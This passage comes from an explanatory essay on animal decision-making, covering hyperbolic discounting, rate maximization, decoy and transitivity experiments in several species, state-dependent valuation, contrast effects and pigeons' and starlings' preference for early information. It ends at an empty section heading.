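So exponential discounting is optimal only if the forager has nothing else to do. If it could be feeding elsewhere, then with long enough delays both rewards are worth less than the food it would miss while waiting, and it should choose the quicker one to get away sooner. If it will face the same choice indefinitely, it should choose the reward that gives it more food per minute. Suppose it can have two seeds after one minute or four after four minutes, with no risk of interruption. The smaller reward is better, because it yields two seeds a minute and the larger yields one. If both delays are ten minutes longer, the larger reward is better, at 0.29 seeds a minute compared with 0.18.

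The reversals observed in experiments go in the direction expected when choices are repeated. This is good evidence for rate maximization in pigeons that work through one trial after another. It is less convincing for people choosing between sums of money, because they can keep earning while they wait a month for a payment.

In another explanation, a forager doesn't know how often interruptions happen but can learn, as it waits, from the fact that none has happened yet. As Fawcett and colleagues recount, Sozou (1998) showed that this can produce hyperbolic discounting. If the forager's uncertainty about the interruption rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of still getting the reward after a delay D is 1 / (1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic curve. With k at 0.1 a minute, the reward keeps half its value after 10 minutes and a quarter after 30.

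This explains why adding the same delay to both rewards can change the forager's choice. It doesn't explain why an animal would choose the later reward and then switch when the sooner one was near. When it chooses, a forager that learns in this way has already taken into account what it would learn from an uninterrupted wait.

### How a rate maximizer appears to discount

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, went further and derived the whole discounting curve of an agent that maximizes its long-term rate of reward. They define the value of a pursuit as the immediate reward that the agent would find equally good. Suppose the pursuit yields r and takes time t, and between one such pursuit and the next the agent spends time T elsewhere and earns g per unit of time there. Taking the pursuit gives it an overall rate of (r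 + gT) / (t + T). An immediate reward v would give it (v + gT) / T. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives

v = (r − g · t) / (1 + t / T).

The numerator subtracts what the agent could have earned elsewhere during the pursuit, as in the earlier formulas. The denominator is hyperbolic because a longer pursuit takes up a larger share of the agent's total time, which Sutlief and colleagues call the apportionment cost. If the agent earns nothing elsewhere, g is zero and the result is an ordinary hyperbolic curve with k equal to 1/T. The agent's apparent impatience then depends only on how much time it spends between pursuits.

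The formula also accounts for two effects that researchers have often cited as signs of irrationality. People tend to discount large sums less than small ones (the magnitude effect) and losses less than gains (the sign effect). Suppose an agent spends 10 minutes elsewhere between pursuits and earns 2 units in that time. A reward of 10 units that takes 10 minutes is worth an immediate (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 units, or 40% of its face value. A reward of 20 units that takes equally long is worth 9, or 45%. A loss of 10 units that takes 10 minutes is as bad as an immediate loss of 6, or 60%. An observer who looked only at these percentages would think that the agent's patience varied, but the agent is maximizing its rate of reward in every case.

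### The errors that remain

Sutlief and colleagues don't try to justify everything animals do. An animal's decisions are close to optimal when it meets one item at a time and can accept it or pass it up. But when it has to choose between two rewards, it takes the smaller, sooner one too often, even when the larger one would give it a higher long-term reward rate. Rate maximization can't explain that bias.

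The Malapportionment Hypothesis is that animals give too little weight to time spent outside a pursuit relative to time spent in it. This fits the difference between accepting or rejecting a single pursuit and choosing between pursuits. A pursuit is worth accepting whenever r is greater than g · t, a condition that doesn't include T. So an animal that knows how much it can earn elsewhere will accept and reject the right pursuits even if it badly misjudges T. But T does affect comparisons between pursuits of different lengths, and underestimating it makes long ones look worse.

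The same agent spends 10 minutes elsewhere, earning 0.2 units a minute. It can have 4 units after 1 minute, worth about 3.5, or 8 units after 6 minutes, worth about 4.3, so it should wait for the larger reward. If it behaves as though it spent only 4 minutes elsewhere, the values become about 3.0 and 2.7, and it takes the smaller reward. This lowers its overall rate from 0.63 to 0.55 units a minute.

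A well-known set of experiments shows the same bias more starkly. Each trial had the same total length whichever reward the animal chose, so taking the sooner reward meant waiting longer for the next trial. A rate maximizer would therefore always take the larger reward, but the review *Rationalizing Decision-Making* cites many studies in which animals did not always do so. Behavioural ecologists responded by proposing that animals maximize the rate within a single trial and ignore the wait afterwards. In the formula of Sutlief and colleagues, the agent does this as its estimate of T shrinks to zero, ranking rewards by r / t.

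The hypothesis describes the mistake without explaining why evolution has left it in place. Selection may not have been able to remove it easily. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* models populations that have adapted to a nearby reward and would have to become worse off before they could reach a better one further in the future. For them to make the move, the later reward must be 1.5 to 2.5 times as large if it is twice as far away, and up to 20 times as large if it is three or four times as far away. On this account, a preference for short-term rewards is often suboptimal.

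Alternatively, the mistake may rarely matter outside the laboratory. Fawcett and colleagues argue that wild animals seldom face a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. If they mostly meet food one item at a time, underestimating T does them almost no harm, so there has been little selection against it.

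## Animal tests of consistency, and what better controls show

Inconsistent choice benefits the foragers in these models, but only because the modellers chose circumstances in which it would. Biologists have looked for inconsistency in real animals, usually by letting them choose repeatedly between foods or mates. They have reported it in insects, birds, frogs and even a slime mould. However, some of these animals were in different states when they made the seemingly conflicting choices, and some of the reported preference cycles may be due to chance.

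### The main claims

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), fifteen honeybees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they supplied. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Fixed values could explain the other twelve bees' choices.

An experiment published in 2001 found a more uniform pattern in gray jays, which hide food for the winter. Twelve wild jays in Ontario chose between two wire tubes with raisins inside, and going further in presumably seemed more dangerous. Option A was one raisin 28 cm into a tube, B was two raisins at 42 cm, and C was three raisins at 56 cm. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options. On average, the jays chose A over B on 71% of visits and B over C on 82%, but A over C on only 48%.

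*Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) tested how a decoy affected the choices of sixteen wild rufous hummingbirds. The birds were offered a large flower (45 microlitres of 30% sugar solution) and a strong one (15 microlitres at 40%). The decoy had 10 microlitres at 35%, so it was worse than the strong flower in both volume and concentration. In people, a decoy like this tends to increase the share of the option that beats it on both counts, which psychologists call the attraction effect. The hummingbirds instead shifted toward the large flower, whose share of visits to the two original flowers rose from 59% to about 66% when the decoy was present. This breaks the constant-ratio rule, but the group as a whole didn't violate regularity, because the large flower's share of *all* visits fell to 54%. In *Context-dependent violations of rational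 choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002), the animals shifted toward the option that the decoy resembled, as people do.

The most dramatic reversal comes from female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. In *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015), Lea and Ryan played females recordings of three simulated males. Science News' *Decoy switches frogs’ mating call preference* reports that B repeated its call fastest, A was intermediate, and the decoy C had a low but slow call.

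| Calls played | Chose B (fastest) | Chose A (intermediate) | Chose C (decoy) | Females tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 63% | 37% | | 118 |
| A and C | | 84% | 16% | 90 |
| B and C | 69% | | 31% | 90 |
| All three | 28% | 55% | 17% | 40 |
| All three, with C out of reach | 39% | 61% | | 79 |

Adding C raised A's share from 37% to 55%, or to 61% when C's call came from the ceiling, where no frog could reach it. Both are large violations of regularity. If the choices were independent, a difference as large as the first would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and one as large as the second about 0.1%.

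Organisms without brains can also choose inconsistently. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* discusses the slime mould Latty studied, whose preference between two foods changes when a poorer one is added. The paper considers positive feedback as a possible cause, where the more of an organism or colony has gone to one option, the more of the rest follows. House-hunting ants also choose as a group, but they satisfy IIA in some situations, so collective choice doesn't always lead to inconsistency.

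### Decoys that change how much an animal eats

An experimenter can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them. If one option is a decoy, trying it affects how much the animal has eaten by the time it chooses. Schuck-Paim and colleagues designed their starling experiments to separate this effect from any effect of the decoy on how the birds compared the other options.

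The birds pecked at coloured keys, waited, and received food. After each meal there was a fixed pause of 60 seconds.

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large option | 5 units | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick option | 2 units | 4 seconds | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 units | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Quick decoy | 1 unit | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.9 |

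Starlings' preferences depend strongly on the ratio of food to delay. The large and quick options had the same ratio, and each decoy had half that ratio. But because of the pause, the large decoy fed the birds four times as fast as the quick decoy.

If starlings judge options by comparing them, the large decoy should make the large option more attractive, since the large option gives the same food as the decoy in half the time. To find out what hunger would do, Schuck-Paim and colleagues first tested ten birds without decoys, giving them free food that matched what one or the other decoy would have supplied. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008, meaning that a difference this big would arise less than 0.8% of the time if free food had no effect). So if decoys affect choice through hunger, the large decoy should make the large option less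 attractive, because it supplies more food than the other decoy.

Twelve other starlings then trained for 20 sessions with one decoy and then 20 with the other. Six birds ate only what they earned, and they tended to prefer the large option more strongly when they trained with the quick decoy, as the hunger explanation predicts (p = 0.06). The other six got extra food to make up the difference in intake between the two decoys, and the decoys had no detectable effect on their preference (p = 0.68).

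Each session included trials with and without the decoy. Within a treatment, the birds' preference between the large and quick options was about the same in both kinds of trial, whether or not they received supplementary food. Regularity seemed to fail only when the researchers compared two-option trials from one treatment with three-option trials from the other, and only in the group with unequal intake (p = 0.049). This is an apparent violation, meaning an inconsistency that disappears once the options or the chooser's state are fully described.

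With only six birds per group, a modest decoy effect could have gone unnoticed, and p-values of 0.06 in one group and 0.68 in the other don't establish that the groups differed. The stronger evidence is that extra food had an effect even without decoys. Also, only in the group without supplements, the preference for the large option grew faster over a session with the quick decoy than with the large decoy (p = 0.006), as expected if the birds' intake was diverging.

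The same confound may explain the hummingbirds' choices. Bateson and colleagues estimated that the large flower supplied 92 joules a second, the strong flower 82 and the decoy 60. Birds that spent some of their visits on the decoy would have taken in less energy, which could have made them favour the richest flower, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the birds did shift towards it. Bateson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the birds paid attention mainly to volume. In that case, the decoy would have been most like the strong flower and taken mostly visits that would otherwise have gone to that flower.

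Seven of the sixteen hummingbirds visited one of the original flowers more often after the decoy arrived, which neither the decoy's similarity nor any fixed set of values would explain. But these increases were between one and nine visits per hundred, and chance often produces differences of seven. More birds changed their ratio of visits to the large and strong flowers than chance would predict. However, the flower colours also changed between the two tests, so every bird had to learn them again. Repeating the two-flower test with new colours would have shown how much this affected the birds' choices.

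Hunger can also explain an apparent violation of IIA in an earlier experiment on gray jays. One group first chose between one and three raisins at the same depth in a tube, while another chose between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three raisins further in, and the second group took the riskier three raisins more often. The groups differed in their past options, but also in how many raisins they had already collected, about 62 per bird in the first group and about 25 in the second. The second group therefore had more to gain from a large reward.

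The jays' near-cycle is harder to explain this way. They earned about 1.3 raisins a visit when choosing between A and B, 2.2 between B and C, and 2.0 between A and C. If getting less food makes jays take more risks, they should have chosen the riskier option most often when the options were A and B. They chose it on 29% of those visits, compared with 52% of visits when the options were A and C. The experimenter also varied the order of the tests across birds. The frogs were choosing between recorded calls, so their choices didn't earn them any food.

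### Telling a cycle from chance

Researchers also use shares of choices to test transitivity. Suppose an animal takes A over B and B over C more than half the time. There are three standards for how often it should take A over C:

- weak stochastic transitivity: at least half the time
- moderate stochastic transitivity: at least as often as in the weaker of the other two preferences
- strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as in the stronger of the other two.

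An animal can meet the weak standard and appear to fail it. Suppose an animal clearly prefers A to B and B to C, but takes A over C only 55% of the time. In a test of 20 choices between A and C, there is a 25% chance that it will take C more often than A and seem to have a cycle. Among fifteen such animals, we should expect three or four apparent cycles. The honeybee experiment had about as many, so it is good evidence of intransitivity only if every preference in each bee's cycle was strong.

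Changing rankings can produce real cycles in the shares even if each ranking is transitive, but only up to a limit. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so over many choices the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. For the jays, the total is 71% + 82% + 52% = 205%. The birds varied enough that an excess of five points could easily be chance, so this test doesn't rule out changing rankings.

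The jays' choices look more like the result of a rule that compares the two options, such as staying near the entrance unless the deeper tube has at least two more raisins, than of changes in boldness. That rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If only a jay's willingness to go deep into a tube varied from visit to visit, its preference for A over C would lie between its other two preferences in strength, but in all twelve birds it was weaker than both. The experimenter favoured another possibility, a model in which a bird takes account of its future choices and the errors it will make in them, but didn't claim that the jays gained anything by being intransitive.

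Researchers disagree about how best to test for transitivity. Some want to abandon weak stochastic transitivity and check only whether a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices. Others reply that the statistics for that check assume independent choices, which people's choices often are not. They want experimenters to measure error rates by repeating each problem. *Identifying nontransitive preferences* uses response times as well as choices. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times help to distinguish preference from noise. Of the cycles for which the method could identify preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another reflected non-transitive preferences rather than noise. No model that adds noise to a fixed utility for each option can account for these cycles.

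### What a frog can learn from a bad call

Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, argues that the frogs may be choosing the best male they can, given how little they know. He infers a fixed ranking from their choices between two males, with B best, A second and C worst. If pairs were easier to judge the more they differed in value, females would make the fewest mistakes with B and C. But they chose the worse male 31% of the time from that pair and only 16% of the time from A and C. Natenzon argues that the better male is easier to identify between A and C because their calls are similar.

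Suppose a female can tell that male A is better than male C but has learned nothing useful about male B. From best to worst, the three could be B-A-C, A-B-C or A-C-B. If these orders are equally likely, A is the best male in two cases out of three, so she should choose A. If she had heard only A and B, she would have had no reason to favour either, so hearing the decoy, C, gives her information about A even though C isn't worth choosing.

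In practice she also has some evidence about B. If A and B are the only options, she should choose B whenever the evidence favours it. Once she knows that A is better than C, she should choose B only if the evidence favours it by more than two to one. Females picked A over B 37% of the time without the decoy, which suggests that their evidence was weak and would seldom favour B that strongly. If they are certain that A is better than C and the noise in their evidence is normally distributed, B's share should fall from 63% to about 24%. The actual shares were 28% when the decoy was within reach and 39% when it wasn't.

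On this account, the frogs' choices are a violation under limits. They remain inconsistent even after the choice is fully described, but they follow from the best policy available to a noisy or limited chooser. The argument relies on the assumption that females treat the three calls as coming from males drawn at random from the same population. That is reasonable at a pond, but the experimenters designed call C to be inferior.

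Lea, one of the experimenters, suggests a simpler rule in UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015). She says that females must choose quickly because of predators and may do better than chance by avoiding the extreme option. It should be possible to test the two explanations by giving females more time to listen. If Natenzon is right, the reversal should shrink, because better evidence about B would outweigh what they learn from C. A fixed rule against extremes would produce the same reversal however long they listened.

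Female frogs chose B over A 63% of the time, A over C 84%, and B over C 69%. These choices fail strong stochastic transitivity because 69% is less than 84%, but they meet the moderate standard because 69% is more than 63%. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes such cases from economics, psychology and biology, and shows that fixed utilities can account for all of them if some pairs are harder to compare than others. The jays' choices fail even the moderate standard, so this explanation doesn't cover them.

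### One difference or two

Animals are much more consistent when the options differ in only one way. In experiments published in 2013, starlings learned either five options that differed in delay or six that differed in the chance of food, and then chose from sets of two and three. They met the strong standard of transitivity and didn't violate IIA. According to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, the slime mould also reliably picks the better of two options that differ in one attribute, such as temperature or food concentration.

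*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) tested fifteen mice living in groups, using four water dispensers that identified each mouse by an electronic tag. Rewards differed in volume in some tests, from 6 to 22 microlitres, and in probability in others, from 20% to 80%. The mice made an average of 585 visits per session and showed no significant violations of transitivity, IIA or regularity. For volume, however, the tests of strong transitivity found no significant differences in either direction, so they show only that the mice didn't clearly violate it.

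Rivalan and colleagues conclude that animals usually choose consistently when experimenters control their state and what they know. But they note that, with one exception, researchers had found violations of consistency only when options differed in more than one way. The jays had to trade raisins off against danger, while the mice compared only volumes of water, so the mouse results don't cast much doubt on the jay results.

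Starlings are more directly relevant, because they have stayed consistent even with complicated options. *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker* (Schuck-Paim, 2003) reports several experiments, including some with options that differed in more than one attribute and some with risky options. One followed up a study in which hummingbirds preferred flowers with constant nectar to moderately variable ones, but switched when highly variable flowers were also available. Schuck-Paim gave starlings options with variable delays and separated the effect of training from that of the options on offer. The birds' preferences were generally stable across the experiments, and she concluded that violations of consistency may be confined to particular conditions.

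Starlings may be consistent because they evaluate each option separately. *Choosing fast and simply* tests a race model, in which each option triggers a response after a variable delay and the bird takes whichever option does so first. The model predicts that a bird will respond faster, on average, to an option it picks from a pair than to the same option by itself, because when its response to that option would be slow, it often takes the other one first. If the bird compared the options first, choosing should take extra time. The starlings' response times fit the race model.

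Monkeys may compare options more. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* (Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies of decoys in primates. Three found an attraction effect and three found none. Two of the three positive studies had first adjusted the amounts of food until each animal was nearly indifferent between the main options. Decoys are more likely to change a choice between nearly equal options, but the animal then probably loses little by switching.

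One of those two studies, *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)* (Marini, Boschetti and colleagues, 2022), tested fourteen capuchins, which chose between two pieces of a favourite food and a varying amount of another food. When the researchers added a single piece of the favourite food as a decoy, the monkeys chose the two pieces more often (p = 0.002). The effect disappeared when they had to choose quickly, as expected if decoys work through comparisons that take time.

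When the decoy was a half portion of the *other* food, the monkeys' choices again shifted toward their favourite. The researchers call this a repulsion effect, though only six monkeys had usable trials. A simpler explanation is that the monkeys' tastes had changed since the baseline tests, which always came first. Five monkeys had usable trials with both decoys at amounts of the other food large enough that they had preferred it at baseline. With no time limit, these five chose as follows.

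| Condition | Share choosing the favourite food |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no decoy | 31% |
| Decoy meant to help the favourite food | 56% |
| Decoy meant to help the other food | 60% |

If the decoys were responsible, it is odd that their design made so little difference. Badly designed decoys had no such effect, which counts against a general drift in tastes, but those trials came from different monkeys. Mixing trials with and without decoys in the same sessions, as in the starling experiment, would show whether the decoys were responsible.

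Decoys can also affect animals in the wild. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) put out food for swamp wallabies at 45 places in an Australian forest. The wallabies liked two of the foods equally. When a richer food was nearby but out of reach under wire mesh, they were more likely to switch away from the food that resembled it. The study compared choices place by place, because an average can hide individual shifts in opposite directions. The wallabies had been able to eat the richer food on the two previous days, so their diet differed as well as their options. But the portions were at most about 20 grams of dry food for an animal of at least 13 kilograms, so this probably had little effect on their appetite.

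When the mesh was off and all three foods were available, the wallabies seemed to choose at random and took the richest food least often, although they preferred it to each of the others when offered only two foods. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that three complex foods were too many for the wallabies to process. If so, the inconsistency was a mistake rather than a hidden form of good judgement.

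Inconsistency in animals therefore seems to be real but less common than the list of species suggests. Differences in the animals' state explain the starlings' decoy effect, and could also explain the hummingbirds' decoy effect and the jays' response to their past options. The honeybees' cycles could be due to chance. The frogs' reversal is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may be the best use of poor information. The jays' near-cycle is the best evidence that animals sometimes value an option differently depending on what they compare it with.

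An option's value can also depend on what else was available when the animal learned about it. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds chose between two options that both delivered food after 10 seconds. The birds had learned about one in a setting where it was the better option and the other in a setting where it was the worse. All seven preferred the one that had been better in its setting, choosing it on 70% of trials on average. They still remembered the delays, since they chose a 5-second delay over a 10-second delay 80% of the time when both had been the better option in training.

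## Values learned in the past: hunger, contrast and information

Starlings' preferences can also depend on how hungry they were when they learned about each source of food.

### Food met when hungry

In an experiment published in 2005, starlings learned to peck one key for food while they were hungry and a different key after they had eaten. The keys appeared in separate sessions, so the birds couldn't compare them. The key from the well-fed sessions always delivered food after 10 seconds. The key from the hungry sessions took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. When the experimenters then offered both keys at once, the birds strongly preferred the one from the hungry sessions if the delays were equal. The preference weakened as that key became slower, but the birds became indifferent only when it took 75% longer than the other.

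Hunger at the time of the test made no difference. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, call this state-dependent valuation learning. On their account, an animal gives a food source a value when it learns about it, based on the animal's state at that time.

Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer (2006), in *State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate*, reported the same bias in grasshoppers. They preferred food they had eaten when low on energy, and according to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, it again didn't matter how hungry they were when tested. Banded tetras, a kind of fish, learned one response for food when deprived and another when nearly full. In results replotted in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, the fish chose the response from the deprived sessions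 more than half the time in both states.

Hard work can also raise the value of a food. In an experiment described in *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, starlings had to make either four or sixteen one-metre flights to earn identical food. Later, when neither signal required any flights, they preferred the one that had required sixteen. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that the birds were therefore not choosing to work harder.

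Zentall's *Justification of Effort or Within-Trial Contrast?* reports similar effects in pigeons, children and adults, but offers a different explanation, that food seems better when it follows something unpleasant. That should apply to any unpleasant event, but starlings trained with different waiting times instead of different amounts of work showed no preference, perhaps because waiting wasn't unpleasant enough.

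The birds seem to have remembered each key's delay correctly. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, the experimenters sometimes left a key lit for a minute without giving food. Starlings peck fastest around the time they expect food, and their pecking peaked at about 10 seconds for both 10-second keys, although they preferred the one that had been the better of its pair. A key's history can even cancel out a real difference in delay. In another test, starlings were indifferent between a 10-second key that had been the worse of its pair and a 14-second key that had been the better. When they learned about the same two delays side by side, they preferred the shorter one.

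A fixed ranking of the keys could explain all these choices, so they needn't violate transitivity or IIA. But they violate path independence, the principle that a decision should depend on what the chooser knows about the current situation and not on how that situation arose. As a result, a bird may wait longer than necessary for the same meal. These results also complicate decoy experiments, because a decoy that changes how much a bird eats during training could affect both the values the bird learns and its later hunger.

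### Why hunger might be worth remembering

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli observed that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Kacelnik and colleagues apply the same idea to food. A seed benefits a starving bird more than a full one, so a bird that remembers how much each food benefited it will overvalue the foods it ate when hungry. Like impatience, this bias does little harm if wild birds rarely have to choose between foods.

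McNamara, Trimmer and Houston proposed in 2012 that the bias could be useful in its own right. In their evolutionary simulation, as Fawcett and colleagues describe it, the environment alternates slowly between rich and poor conditions, and a different food is best in each. The animals can't perceive these conditions directly, but low energy reserves are a sign that times are poor. Natural selection favours learning more from food eaten when hungry, because choosing the right food matters most in poor times.

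Suppose berries provide 6 units of energy a day in rich times and 1 in poor times, while roots provide 3 and 2. An animal needs 2 units a day to survive, is full in rich times and hungry in poor ones, and remembers a single value for each food. If it remembers the average yield, berries are worth 3.5 and roots 2.5, so it eats berries and starves in the next long poor spell. Now suppose it remembers food eaten while hungry as four times as valuable. Berries are then worth (6 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 5 and roots (3 + 4 × 2) / 2 = 5.5, so the animal eats roots and survives. In rich times it gets only 3 units a day instead of 6, but that is still more than it needs.

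If an experimenter gives this animal two identical foods, one when it is hungry and one when it is full, it will value the one it got when hungry four times as highly as the other.

However, the animal in the example could do better still by eating roots when hungry and berries when full. It would then get 6 units in rich times and 2 in poor ones, with no bias in its memory. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) makes a similar objection to the 2012 simulation. In it, Halpern and Seeman describe an arguably much simpler mechanism, based on limits to what an animal can compute, that performs better in the same environment.

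This is awkward for the Bristol modellers, who had dismissed Waksberg and colleagues' result because its comparison left out the best rule. They could reply that a simple rule may do well in one simulated environment and badly in others, whereas an animal that learns values can cope with foods its ancestors never met. That reply would need evidence that state-dependent valuation performs best across a realistic range of environments. For now, the simulation shows only that the bias can be better than unbiased learning, not that selection would produce it.

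### Responding to a change in conditions

Past conditions can also affect how hard an animal works for food. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* traces this research back to 1928, when Elliott switched rats in a maze from bran mash to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. After the switch, the rats entered more blind alleys and ran more slowly, even slower than rats that had received seeds from the start.

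Psychologists call this a successive negative contrast effect. In a positive contrast effect, an animal whose conditions have improved works harder than one that has always had good conditions. Honeybees show negative contrast. Those whose sugar solution drops from 50% to 20% are more likely to abandon it than those that have only ever had 20%. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, mice switched from 32% to 4% sugar solution licked in shorter bursts than mice that had always had 4% (p < 0.001). The effect disappeared by the second test period in mice that handlers moved in a tunnel, but persisted in mice that handlers picked up by the tail.

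McNamara, Fawcett and Houston (2013) showed why an animal's response to the food in front of it should sometimes depend on what it was eating last week. The animal in their model doesn't know how conditions tend to change, so it has to learn this from experience.

For example, suppose there are two kinds of place. In a generous place, a poor day has a 50% chance of being followed by a rich one, and a rich day has a 10% chance of being followed by a poor one. In a harsh place, these two chances are swapped. An animal starts by treating the two kinds of place as equally likely, then updates its estimate each day based on whether conditions changed.

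| Last eleven days | Chance that the place is generous | Chance of a rich day tomorrow | Sensible response today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rich, then one poor | 98% | 49% | Rest and wait |
| Eleven poor | 0.3% | 10% | Work hard |
| Ten poor, then one rich | 2% | 51% | Work hard while it lasts |
| Eleven rich | 99.7% | 90% | Take it easy |

The first two animals are both having a poor day. If foraging is dangerous, the one used to rich days should stay hidden, because food will probably be easier to get soon. The one used to poor days has to forage anyway, because it can't count on conditions improving soon. The same reasoning explains the positive contrast in the last two rows.

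If the animals already knew which kind of place they were in, the previous ten days would be irrelevant and both should do the same thing on a poor day. The argument therefore depends on autocorrelation, on uncertainty about the pattern of change, and on that pattern lasting long enough to be worth learning.

According to the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past*, the model's predictions closely match experiments from the 1940s, in which rats ran more slowly for a small reward if they were used to a large one. But Fawcett and colleagues point out that standard tests of contrast remove any connection between past and future conditions. A rat that slows down after its reward shrinks gains nothing, because conditions won't improve.

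Some contrast effects may be partly due to taste aversion. Boakes, Badolato and Rehn (2024), in *Taste aversion learning during successive negative contrast*, switched rats from sugar solution to a less palatable drink with a new taste. The rats developed an aversion to the new taste, which could account for some of their reluctance to drink. Taste aversion can't explain why rats run more slowly for a smaller amount of the same food. Another common explanation is that the drop in reward frustrates the animal. This is compatible with the model, since the brain could use frustration to make the animal hold back.

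### Giving up food for useless information

Some birds accept far less food in exchange for finding out early whether any is coming. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered six starlings a choice between two keys. One gave food on 20% of trials, and as soon as the bird pecked it, a colour showed whether food was coming. The other gave food on 50% of trials, but its colours did not indicate whether food was coming. With either key, the bird had to wait 10 seconds for the outcome and could do nothing to change it.

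By the last three sessions, the starlings were choosing the informative key 99.9% of the time. Its chance of giving food was only 20%, so they got 60% less food than they could have. They kept choosing it when the experimenters lowered that chance to 15% and then 10%. At 5%, they still chose it about 75% of the time on average, though the birds varied too much for this to differ reliably from chance. They switched to the other key only when the informative key never gave food.

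The birds understood the colours. When they could choose between the colours directly, they chose the one that guaranteed food over the uninformative ones 83% to 89% of the time, and only 4% to 6% of the time did they choose the one that ruled out food.

Researchers had already found the same preference in pigeons. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, began with two options that each gave food half the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the one that signalled the outcome, even after its chance of food fell to 25% and then 12.5%. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, pigeons also prefer a 20% chance of ten pellets to a guaranteed three, although the gamble yields only two on average.

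Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the experiment to a hunt. Once a predator can tell that its prey will escape, it gives up the chase and looks for something else, so in the wild early bad news saves time. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait the full 10 seconds, but it may value the option as if it could leave as soon as it got the bad news.

Suppose a predator searches for s seconds before each chase, a full chase lasts t seconds, and the chance of a catch is p. If the predator always chases to the end, its catch rate is p / (s + t). If it learns immediately whether it will succeed and abandons every hopeless chase, the rate is p / (s + p · t). If the predator ignores search time when it compares these two options, the rates become p / t and 1 / t. The value of the informative option, where it learns the outcome immediately, no longer depends on p, which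 would explain why the starlings hardly reacted when that option's chance of food fell.

This explanation implies that the information must come early. To test that, the experimenters gave another group of starlings the same information at the end of the 10 seconds instead of the beginning. These birds almost never chose the 20% key.

The experimenters also tested whether birds like the informative key because a signal for food is a pleasant surprise. They removed that signal but kept the one for no food. The birds at first preferred the 50% key, but once they had learned how the keys worked, they chose the 20% key 97.7% of the time. Their choices oddly got worse as they learned more, which fits the hunting explanation because a bird first has to learn which signal means that waiting is pointless.

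The weak point is the search time. The starlings waited 25 seconds between trials, and with a gap that long the 50% key would be better even if they could leave as soon as they got bad news.

| Situation | Rewards per minute, 20% informative key | Rewards per minute, 50% uninformative key |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment, with no way to leave | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Leaving at bad news, 25 seconds between trials | 0.44 | 0.86 |
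| Leaving at bad news, no time between trials | 6 | 3 |

With a 10-second chase, the informative option is better only if the search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. So the ability to abandon a chase explains why birds might ignore the wait after bad news, but not why they ignore the time between trials. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that birds ignore the time between trials because it is common to both options. This looks like the same error Sutlief and colleagues found in choices between sooner and later rewards.

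González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, ran six rats through a maze with an informative route that led to food 20% of the time and an uninformative one that led to food 50% of the time. The rats chose the informative route on about 6% of free choices. The researchers then added doors that let the rats leave a tunnel and start again. The rats soon used the door in the foodless tunnel on more than 84% of trials and never used the others, but they didn't choose the informative route any more often.

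Their choice was sensible, because running the tunnel normally took less than two seconds and leaving it saved little time. But rats also usually prefer the better option in standard chambers with 10-second waits. People mostly do the same. In one study, sixty non-gamblers chose the poorer option 26% of the time.

Pigeons are not especially good at using bad news. When researchers gave them a key for escaping, they used it about 26% of the time when trials were 10 seconds apart and 80% when they were one second apart. The hunting explanation would suggest this pattern, since leaving makes more sense when another opportunity is close. But it is then odd that rats, which readily abandon hopeless trials, don't share the pigeons' preference. That preference also disappears when pigeons have to press a treadle instead of pecking a key, so it may have more to do with how they respond to lit keys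 than with hunting.

*Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a further result that the hunting explanation can't account for. Some pigeons preferred a key that signalled food half the time to one that signalled food every time. Ignoring the wait after a signal of no food would make the two keys equally attractive, but it wouldn't explain a preference for the less reliable one.

### Testing the mismatch explanation

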